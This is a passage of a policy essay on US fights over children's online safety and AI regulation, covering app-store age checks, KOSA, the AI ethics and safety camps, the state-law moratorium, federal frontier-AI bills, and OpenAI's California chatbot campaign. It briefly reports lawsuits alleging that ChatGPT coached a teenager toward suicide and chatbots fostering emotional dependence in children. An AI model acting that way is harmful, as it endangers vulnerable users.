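On 6 July the Supreme Court refused to block Texas's app-store age-verification law while the case continues (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). Groups that filed briefs supporting the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the trade group challenging the law, included the free-speech organisation FIRE, the libertarian Cato Institute and Chamber of Progress, which technology companies fund (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026, *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Paxton*). The Fifth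 Circuit heard the full argument in August and seemed to be considering sending the case back to Judge Pitman (Swift, 2026, *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law*).

A separate case concerns a Texas law that makes platforms filter what minors see. In July 2026 a Fifth Circuit panel found that Section 230 preempts the filtering rule, according to Mealey's *Split 5th Circuit Affirms One Injunction, Vacates Another In Social Media Law Row* (2026). In October the full court set that opinion aside to rehear the case. States that want to control what platforms show children therefore face obstacles from both the First Amendment and Section 230, while a law about downloads may avoid both.

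### Two bills in Congress in 2026

In March 2026, a House committee approved the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act on a party-line vote. The act combined 12 bills and contained a version of KOSA without the duty of care. Platforms would instead need "reasonable policies" against harms such as threats of violence, sexual exploitation and drug sales. The competing Senate bill also covers eating disorders, depression and anxiety. A platform with a written policy on drug sales might satisfy the House version while still recommending dieting videos to a girl with anorexia. Under the Senate version, the FTC could ask whether the company had taken reasonable care to prevent that.

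Preemption divided the House as well. In June the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed to let states pass stricter laws, including ones with a duty of care. Pallone called the federal rule "a floor, not the ceiling". Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the bill passed on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, clearing the two-thirds majority required under a fast-track procedure by 11 votes.

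These concessions did not unite the critics. Dropping the duty of care lost the bill the support of child-safety groups without winning over the civil-liberties groups. Blumenthal had already called the revised bill "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). FIRE said it would give officials "unprecedented power to reshape the internet". EFF argued that platforms would demand licences, passports or face scans to avoid liability for teenagers they should have recognised. The final text also no longer included a clause saying that the bill did not require companies to weaken encryption.

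On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own version of KOSA, as Hagen (2026) reports in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. The bill would require platforms to use "reasonable care" to avoid harming minors. The committee also advanced three other bills, including protections for children who use chatbots. The two chambers still have to settle the question that stopped them in 2024. The federal app-store bill, which a House subcommittee approved in December 2025, also has a preemption clause, so its supporters may have to decide whether they prefer a national rule to the state laws they have already won.

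### Where the groups and companies stand

The two proposals sort people differently, as the table shows.

| | KOSA's duty of care | Age checks by app stores |
|---|---|---|
| National Center on Sexual Exploitation | Supports | Supports |
| EFF and FIRE | Oppose | Oppose |
| Senator Mike Lee | Voted against it in 2024 | Sponsors the federal bill |
| Meta | Did not endorse it in 2024 | Supports |
| Snap | Endorsed it in 2024 | Supports |
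| Apple | Endorsed it in 2025 | Opposes |
| Google | Did not endorse it in 2024 | Opposes |

Meta and Apple each favour the rule that would fall mainly on the other. The campaign groups are more consistent, and they would disagree even without the two companies. EFF thinks checking everyone's age is itself harmful, while the National Center on Sexual Exploitation thinks it is a small burden worth accepting to protect children. No wording can fully satisfy both, although a duty limited to features such as autoplay would come closer than any bill Congress has voted on.

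State lawyers have so far obtained more from Meta than Congress has. In late August 2026 the company agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by 48 states, the District of Columbia and US territories that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to hook children. Ortutay reports that Meta also promised to strengthen its own age checks, accept regular outside audits of them, and meet targets for how many minors it mistakes for adults. Meta had argued for almost three years that app stores should check ages, but now it has to do much of that work itself. Child-safety groups therefore have good reason to care more about the states' power to sue than about any single clause in the House bill. For EFF, the settlement creates a new privacy problem because it makes Meta learn more about its users' ages.

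## AI: two camps of critics and the fight over state laws

The ACLU and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation took opposite sides on the Kids Online Safety Act, but both want states to stay free to regulate AI. In July 2025, a similarly mixed set of critics helped defeat a ten-year ban on state AI laws in the Senate. They have had much less success getting Congress to pass its own AI rules, partly because they disagree about which dangers matter most. The best-known disagreement is between AI ethics critics and AI safety critics.

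### The two camps

AI ethics critics focus on harms AI already causes, such as biased hiring software, police surveillance, poor conditions for workers who label training data, and the growing power of a few companies. Their organisations include the AI Now Institute in New York, AlgorithmWatch in Berlin and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google.

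AI safety critics focus on catastrophes that very capable AI could cause, especially if people lose control of it. This camp includes the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies in Washington. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, which made some ethics critics suspicious.

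*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes what each camp holds against the other. Ethics critics say that worrying about improbable disasters takes money, talent and attention away from people AI is hurting now. Safety critics say that ethics critics call for justice or inclusion without saying what an engineer should change. Many safety critics also think a disaster that killed everyone would be so bad that even a small chance of it deserves priority.

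The debate also includes people outside these two camps. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) describe accelerationists, who see AI as a force to unleash and whom both camps oppose. Parents' groups, unions and churches also belong to neither camp, and they have exerted much of the political influence in the fight over state laws.

### Who writes papers with whom

To measure how far apart the camps are, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on ethics or safety. A paper that matched only safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", counted as pure safety. On this basis, 45% of the 6,442 papers were pure safety, 46% were pure ethics and fewer than 10% were mixed. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within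 one camp.

The figures for the separate camps are lower, at 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. They can both be lower than the overall figure because a collaboration across the divide counts against each camp but only once in the total. For example, if there were 1,000 collaborations within safety, 773 within ethics and 360 between them, safety authors would stay in their camp in 1,000 of 1,360 cases and ethics authors in 773 of 1,133, while the overall rate would be 1,773 of 2,133. These hypothetical numbers reproduce all three published percentages without including anyone who works on both subjects, yet 51% of the authors had a mixed record. If Roytburg and Miller left those authors out of the count, as the match suggests, the 83% describes the two edges of the field and gives little information about the half in the middle.

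Roytburg and Miller also report that contact between the camps depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors sat on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authorship linking a safety author to an ethics author. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the camp labels at random, so it mostly reflects that a few people write papers with a great many others. Another test showed a clearer difference, with five steps of co-authorship connecting 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled network.

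None of this measures political alliances. People tend to write papers with supervisors, colleagues and others who use the same methods, and they may disagree with those people about a bill. Researchers who have never met can also sign the same letter to Congress. The study doesn't compare these fields with other neighbouring fields, which might keep to themselves just as much without any hostility. Most of the organisations that lobby on AI laws rarely publish at these conferences, so they hardly appear in the data.

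### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some ethics critics think the camp that warns of extinction is useful to AI companies. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) collects several versions of the charge: talk of extinction makes a company's product look powerful, gives its executives a larger say in how to regulate it, and distracts lawmakers from copyright and surveillance.

Writing for AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies have flooded the debate with future dangers. Tobacco companies, by contrast, responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He notes that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. By September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the extinction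 statement and praising voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. Within months, he says, she was pushing to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act.

The order of events fits Kayser-Bril's argument, but it has other explanations. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and officials may have changed their minds about the risks because the technology had changed. Kayser-Bril doubts that executives agreed on the strategy at a secret meeting. He thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

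Part of the charge has been tested experimentally. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, some read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Those who read about threats to humanity rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently worry less about bias, misinformation or job losses, and present harms remained the larger worry throughout. In one experiment they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this was just short of significant after correction for the number of tests, and the next experiment did not repeat the result.

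This is good evidence that members of the public can worry about more than one thing at once. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, where time is limited. If a committee can hold ten hearings a year on AI and uses six for advanced models, it has four left for all other AI issues, whatever voters think. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

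AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that fears about the future did distract governments in 2023, often pushing material harms out of policy debates, and that most of the safety work that followed was voluntary and led by industry. During Britain's AI summit that November, US Vice President Kamala Harris said that some present threats also "feel existential" to the people who suffer them. But showing that safety concerns displaced stronger rules would require evidence that governments would otherwise have passed them. The United States has passed few laws on any aspect of technology in the past twenty years, including aspects nobody connects with extinction.

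*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) disputes the argument that talk of extinction helps AI companies attract investment, dominate policy discussions and make the case for regulating themselves. Even if companies do all three, talk of extinction need not be the cause. Companies in many markets ask to regulate themselves. And if the public thinks a product could be catastrophic as well as unfair, that is a further reason to regulate it now.

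### Safety tests as a reason to wait

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities and promise to add safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe how companies present these tests as rigorous enough for people to trust the promises, but too new to write into law. When California was considering a safety bill in 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the immaturity of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Each new round of research makes the voluntary system look more serious and gives lawmakers another reason to wait.

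Amodei could be right about the science, since a bad test is harder to remove from a law than from a company's policy. Yew and Judge argue that a real safety measure can also help a company avoid binding rules. They do not claim that the tests are worthless or that the companies are insincere.

Yew and Judge find the same double use in tools that ethics critics tend to favour. Google told the European Union that privacy-protecting technology should take priority, and that this would make it difficult to give regulators direct access to data. Yew and Judge also cite the scholar Rodrigo Ochigame's earlier argument that companies promoted "ethical AI" from 2018 to steer governments towards voluntary principles. If Ochigame is right, companies used the ethics critics' own vocabulary for the purpose that those critics now attribute to talk of extinction.

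### Companies also fight safety laws

The fight over the California bill, SB 1047, is evidence against the view that companies want governments to concentrate on catastrophes. The bill covered only the largest developers and a narrow class of advanced models, and it would have required those developers to document and review their safety measures. AI Now Institute, which belongs to the ethics camp, reports that large parts of the industry opposed it "with all their might". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, but fifteen months later his company was lobbying against the bill. Anthropic first opposed it, then said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

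The companies' behaviour fits a weaker version of the charge, that they welcome fear of catastrophe as long as it leads only to voluntary commitments. But safety critics were asking for more than voluntary commitments, and they lost to the same lobbyists who oppose ethics critics.

Companies have also used present harms to play down future ones. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* quotes Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, who wanted less attention to "speculative future risks" and more to current problems such as recognising AI-generated content. The writer, who identifies with the safety camp, suspects that Meta hoped to keep its critics fighting each other. That is possible, but Clegg's remark shows only what Meta argued in public. Neither Kayser-Bril nor Transformer has an internal document like the ones from Facebook's consultants.

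### What the industry argues most often

If extinction were the industry's main argument against regulation, it should appear often in the news. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for ways companies bend regulation to their own interests. They identified 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and political donations to retaliation against whistleblowers, and found 249 instances. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common kind was evading or disputing existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright.

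Forty-nine of the articles contained an argument that excused this conduct. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 and complaints about red tape in 15, followed by appeals to the national interest. Economic competitiveness appeared in 12, and the complaint that existing rules are unclear or fragmented appeared in seven. That complaint is also the usual argument for replacing state laws with a national one. None of the 11 recurring arguments was about extinction, although one of the three periods that Birhane and colleagues studied included the 2023 British summit, where the subject was prominent. Officials who took up the industry's case most often cited competitiveness.

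The sample is small, and how the researchers chose it limits what it can show. Twenty-five of the articles came from a private forum where researchers had been sharing stories about this problem. The other 75 came from a single news agency, Reuters, at times when AI regulation was in the news. "Stifles innovation" leads "red tape" by one article, so the order could easily change in another sample. Two people read each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. Before that discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Because they were looking for arguments against oversight, they might not have counted an executive who warned of extinction while calling for regulation, even if the warning helped the company. Birhane and colleagues say that the study does not measure how far companies have captured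 regulation or what effect the arguments had.

Interviews point in a similar direction. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 policy experts in early 2024, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 of the interviews, the experts said companies influence policy by setting the agenda. Their examples included the race with China and the supposed choice between safety and innovation. Most feared weak rules or none, although most also thought companies had not yet captured American AI policy. One AI ethics researcher complained that attention to one present harm was distracting from another, because the focus on AI-written text and images let police and military uses go unnoticed.

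On this evidence, AI companies use whatever argument suits the rule being debated. They sometimes cite the risk of extinction, but they seem to rely much more on arguments about innovation, cost and competition with China. Both camps of critics have reason to oppose those arguments, and in 2025 Congress gave them an opportunity to do so.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI but no federal rules to replace it. The moratorium threatened laws that mattered to very different people. Colorado had passed a law against discrimination by AI systems, Texas had just passed protections for children, and New York's legislature was about to approve a bill on catastrophic risks.

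Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how the opposition formed. Few people had noticed the clause before the House vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill and then said she would have voted no if she had known about the clause, because it violated states' rights. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that it would undo the state's new child-protection law and that the legislature could not act again for two years. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, and 16 other Republican governors said they supported Trump's aims for AI but would not give up their power to protect citizens. Union leaders and left-wing senators such as Bernie Sanders and Ed Markey also opposed the clause.

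These people could all dislike the moratorium without sharing a view of AI. An official at the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Woolf that sceptics had two sets of concerns, immediate harms and existential threats. Joe Allen, who works with the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon, objected to AI on religious grounds, calling it one of the "most blasphemous endeavors" anyone could undertake. Roger McNamee, an investor who criticises the industry, thought that companies talked about existential risk to raise money and that the technology could not produce it.

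Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so Democrats needed four Republican votes to remove the moratorium. Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin already opposed it. Ted Cruz of Texas, its main defender, tried to save it by agreeing a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, the Republican sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act. Under the compromise, the moratorium would have lasted five years, with some exemptions. Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office, and she abandoned the deal. In the early hours of 1 July, she and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, proposed removing the moratorium, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

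The tally makes the opposition look larger than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the clause because, as one lobbyist told Woolf, everyone could see by then that there weren't enough votes to keep it. The real contest had been over a handful of Republicans. Blackburn's compromise was an attempt at a separate deal, and if its exemptions had satisfied her and the child-safety groups she listened to, the moratorium might have survived in a shorter form. The compromise failed because her allies found out about it in time and objected loudly.

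### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, when House Republican leaders looked for a way to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The leaders gave up in early December after objections from both parties.

On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it found too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the laws stayed in force unless a court blocked them or Congress acted. Birhane and colleagues therefore overstate the order's effect when they describe it as banning state-level AI regulation.

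The order also called for officials to draft a preemption bill that would leave state child-safety laws alone. That exemption addressed Paxton's objection but did nothing for people worried about biased hiring software or loss of control over AI. If the exemption was meant to separate child-safety groups from other critics, it had little success with the conservative groups.

### The Alliance for a Better Future and the June draft

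In 2026, soon after the White House published a light-touch plan for federal AI rules, several conservative organisations launched the Alliance for Better Future. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* lists the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies, the Family Policy Alliance, the American Principles Project and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation among its members. The alliance's chief executive, Janet Kelly, accused technology companies of trying to write the rules in Washington "while eliminating state protections". The alliance planned to spend at least $10 million that year on lobbying and advertising, but some AI companies and their investors were spending far more on the midterm elections.

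In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft that combined federal rules for AI developers with a three-year preemption of state laws. Unlike the moratorium, it offered critics something in exchange for the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. ARI, the ACLU and the AFL-CIO (the main federation of American unions) opposed the preemption clause, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

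This is a harder test of unity than the moratorium, because a safety group could have decided that federal oversight was worth three years without new state laws. ARI rejected the deal, as did groups whose main concerns are civil liberties and jobs. But the draft was easier to refuse because it was only a first offer, had little support and was unlikely to become law. A commission of House Democrats refused to back it, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The Republican majority leader, Steve Scalise, who favours preemption, said he would look elsewhere for a bill.

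Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who helps lead the commission, said legislation needed a real consensus among members of Congress and outside groups. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### The September letter and the Senate talks

Warnings from people inside the companies and a series of incidents involving AI agents raised the pressure on Congress over the summer. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Cantwell, who had helped defeat the moratorium, was among those with concerns and posted hers on X.

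Four other senators thought AI was dangerous enough to need new federal law, but they were promoting three different laws. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted a vote on their AI bill. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce a bill requiring a "kill switch" for AI, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Senators told Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that they expected none of these proposals to advance.

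On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders about what any bill should contain. Their letter, which ARI (2026) published, says that the most advanced AI presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". It makes three main demands:

- The government, and not the companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent auditors should examine advanced models, and companies should have no choice about it.
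- Federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

Safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, Encode AI and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm signed the letter. So did Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media, which are better known for work on consumer protection, elections and children. Demand Progress, a founder of the Freedom from Facebook campaign, signed through its lobbying arm. The Institute for Family Studies, which had joined the Alliance for a Better Future, was the most clearly conservative signer. Individual signers included Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

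The letter therefore reached well beyond the safety camp, but it did not unite the two camps. AI Now, the Distributed AI Research Institute, the ACLU and the AFL-CIO are not among the signatories. They may have disagreed with the letter, or nobody may have asked them to sign. It gave them little reason to, since it does not mention bias, surveillance or work. It calls whistleblower protection and further rules on children's chatbots important but leaves them out of its minimum demands.

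The signatories also avoided details they might have disagreed on. They asked for binding standards without saying what the standards should require, who should enforce them or when a model should be too dangerous to release. Energy could also divide them from ethics critics. In November 2024 ARI was the first name on a letter supporting faster permits for energy projects, which the AI Now Institute treats as the work of fossil fuel companies and technology lobbyists. The September letter does not mention data centres or the power they use.

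### Three federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three substantial proposals on advanced AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Trahan had proposed three years of preemption in June, but by December she had dropped the idea from her revised bill.

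| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Stage | Revised bill | Bill | Discussion draft |
| Main approach | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model | Government evaluators work inside AI companies |
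| Other powers | The least prescriptive of the three | Would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law | Developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

All three meet the September letter's demand about state laws. The FRONTIER Act falls short on binding standards, which the signatories had called a minimum. The SAFE AI Act goes further than the letter in several ways, but most of its measures would take 18 months to begin, and only one Republican supports it.

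Ethics critics would gain less from any of these proposals. A regulator for the most advanced models would not help someone whom an ordinary hiring program had rejected because of her age. But unlike the June draft, the proposals leave state laws alone, so a group that works on hiring software would not have to give anything up. That makes it easier for the group to stay neutral, but doesn't give it a reason to spend money on getting any of them passed.

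### Why blocking a law is easier than writing one

The critics won in July 2025 because each of them, for whatever reason, preferred the status quo to the moratorium. A law can pass only if enough of them prefer the same text to the status quo and some want it badly enough to work for it. Suppose a parents' group, a union and a safety group each score three proposals, with zero meaning no change.

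| Proposal | Parents' group | Union | Safety group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban on state laws | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Federal audits of advanced models, with three years of preemption | −3 | −3 | +1 |
| Federal audits, with state laws kept | 0 | 0 | +4 |

All three groups will fight the ban without needing to discuss anything else. The second proposal would divide them, because the safety group gains and the others lose. ARI opposed a proposal of this kind in June 2026, so it must have valued the federal half of the bargain less, or the state laws more, than the safety group in the table does. Nobody opposes the third proposal, but the safety group would have to campaign for it alone.

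A coalition could try to recruit the others by adding something for each of them, such as rules on children's chatbots or on AI that monitors workers, but every addition can also create opponents. Protecting children from chatbots may require checking users' ages, which EFF opposes, and rules about work could drive away Republicans who would have accepted the audits.

Senate rules add to the difficulty. The moratorium was part of a budget bill that needed only a simple majority, but an ordinary AI bill will usually need 60 votes. Even with their new majorities, Democrats will need votes from Republican senators, and Trump can veto what they pass.

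Lieu's commission plans to give House Democratic leaders its own framework by the end of 2026. If the leaders choose something close to the FRONTIER Act because it requires the least of companies, the organisations that signed the September letter will have to decide whether to support a regulator without binding standards. Some may support it and try to strengthen it later, while others may refuse to support anything less than the minimum in the letter.

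## AI: companies as partners, funders and opponents of their critics

Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, signed the September 2026 letter asking the Senate for binding rules on advanced AI. That January, it had joined OpenAI, which those rules would bind, to promote a California ballot measure on children and chatbots. Several of its usual allies attacked the agreement. Other critics of AI companies have faced subpoenas and large election budgets. The companies also disagree among themselves, so a critic can often find one of them on its side.

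### How two ballot measures became one

In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have made companies meet safety requirements before offering companion chatbots to children. Common Sense Media had sponsored the bill, and in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) it blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" by technology companies. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Newsom did sign a narrower bill by Senator Steve Padilla, which requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind people every three hours that they are talking to AI.

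Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure to let voters pass what Newsom had rejected. In December, OpenAI proposed a rival measure that largely repeated Padilla's law. CalMatters (2026) reports that under both texts, only the measure with more "yes" votes would win. Critics said OpenAI wanted to block stronger protections.

A rival measure can make a compromise attractive to a group that would otherwise refuse it. Suppose Common Sense Media valued its own measure at 100 points, OpenAI's at 20 and a compromise at 70. If a compromise backed by both had an 80% chance of passing, its expected value would be 56 points. With no rival on the ballot, the group's own measure might have a 60% chance, worth 60 points, so the group would refuse the compromise. If OpenAI's measure cut that chance to 40% and had a 40% chance of winning itself, keeping the group's measure on the ballot would be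 worth 48 points, and the compromise would be the better option. OpenAI's filing could have had this effect whether or not the company intended it.

On 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. OpenAI accepted much more than it had proposed in December. Companies would have to estimate users' ages, provide parental controls, undergo independent audits, and stop chatbots from simulating romance with children or making them emotionally dependent. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the measure and called it the strongest of its kind in the United States.

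In return, Common Sense Media gave up two proposed bans, one on students' smartphones in California schools and the other on minors' use of any chatbot capable of erotic or sexually explicit conversation. The merged measure instead required safeguards against such material. This would be much easier for a company to comply with, because it could keep teenagers as users if it filtered what they saw, whereas the chatbot ban might have forced it to turn them away or remove the capability for everyone.

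Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told KQED that the partnership appealed to the company because Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents. He said trust was important for the "societal license to be able to operate". Jim Steyer, the group's founder, said he would use whatever strategy got protections for children into law. The partnership resembles the privacy experiment, in which firms offered better policies to win an endorsement. Lehane's remark is good evidence that OpenAI wanted the endorsement, but it does not show that he also hoped to divide child-safety groups.

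### Objections from other child-safety groups

The agreement divided them anyway. Within weeks, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California wrote a letter that reached state lawmakers. According to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, the two groups argued that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections. They also objected that it focused on "severe harms", defined too narrowly to include emotional distress caused by a chatbot.

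John Bennett, CITED's director, complained that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI and left out groups that had been lobbying together for strong laws. If Bennett is right, this was a separate deal, and a clearer example of one than anything between EDF and the chemical industry in 2013, because both parties announced it.

The measure would also have been hard to change. CalMatters described it as a constitutional amendment, while Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* described it as a change to ordinary state law. LAist reported that legislators would need a two-thirds vote to amend it. If new dangers appeared, Bennett said, "We can't just come back and change this in a year or two." Padilla welcomed the merger but wanted the legislature to write the rules, partly for the same reason. This was probably a better objection than any complaint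 about a single clause, because chatbots change so quickly.

In March the privacy group EPIC and other organisations asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely. EPIC (2026) said the measure would limit families' ability to sue. By then at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations that they linked to ChatGPT, so the company had an interest in how the law defined its liability. Common Sense Media had no such interest but also accepted the text, perhaps because it thought the audits and age checks outweighed any limits on lawsuits.

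### Who paid for the campaign

OpenAI pledged $10 million to the effort. In February Common Sense Media met the measure's opponents, and the sponsors then put the measure on hold and turned to the legislature. The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition then asked child-safety organisations to endorse a list of policy priorities.

The San Francisco Standard found that OpenAI provided all of the coalition's money. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* reports that the coalition's website and its messages to these organisations did not mention the company. Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* calls the coalition a front group founded by lawyers working for OpenAI. At least two organisations withdrew when they learned about the money. One nonprofit leader told the Standard that the emails were "pretty misleading". Josh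 Golin, who runs the children's group Fairplay, learned of OpenAI's involvement before signing and declined to join.

A group that lends its name to a campaign needs to know who is running it. Admittedly, OpenAI had not hidden its support for the ballot measure, and a suspicious recipient might have guessed who was behind a coalition with almost the same name. Some groups might also have endorsed the priorities, which The Standard described as "vague but fairly uncontroversial", even if they had known of OpenAI's role.

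### From the ballot measure to Adam's Law

Padilla and two members of the state Assembly, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks, wrote a bill on the same subject. Bauer-Kahan had also written the bill that Newsom vetoed. The legislature passed the new bill on 31 August 2026, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. People call it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in 2025 and whose parents say ChatGPT coached him.

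| Subject | Merged ballot measure | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Companies estimate users' ages | Companies determine users' ages |
| Audits | Independent, with risks reported to the attorney general | Independent |
| Advertising | None targeted at children | Limits on targeting children |
| Emotional manipulation | Companies must prevent simulated romance and emotional dependence | Companies must take reasonable measures against romantic role-play, excessive flattery and manipulation |
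| Penalties | Investigations and fines by the attorney general | Companies are liable if they fail to take reasonable measures |
| Later changes | Two-thirds of the legislature | Ordinary legislation |

The law kept much of the merged measure and dealt with two of the main objections to it. Common Sense Media could argue that its deal had committed OpenAI to audits and age checks, and the groups that rejected the deal that their resistance had won a broader liability clause and a law the legislature can easily amend. Both may be right, as with the 2016 chemicals law, but nobody has published an account of how each clause came about. The lawsuits over ChatGPT may have influenced legislators more than either side did.

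*California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's talks with the bill's authors sometimes became heated. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law by arguing that it does not allow users under 18. That argument is reasonable if Anthropic actually keeps children out, but otherwise the exemption leaves the children who get through without the law's protection.

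According to *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to speak to Newsom about the bill in the last week of August. He may simply have wanted Newsom to sign it, since OpenAI (2026) told Newsom in a letter dated 28 August that it strongly supported the bill. OpenAI praised the bill for treating AI differently from social media and for letting chatbots remember earlier conversations with teenagers. It also wrote that further study would provide "opportunities to improve key provisions", which suggests that it expects to seek changes.

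### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

A year earlier, OpenAI had subpoenaed other critics. Elon Musk, one of its founders, was suing the company, and several nonprofits were objecting to its plan to convert to a for-profit structure. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that, as part of the Musk case, OpenAI demanded documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. The nonprofits called the subpoenas overly broad and a form of intimidation.

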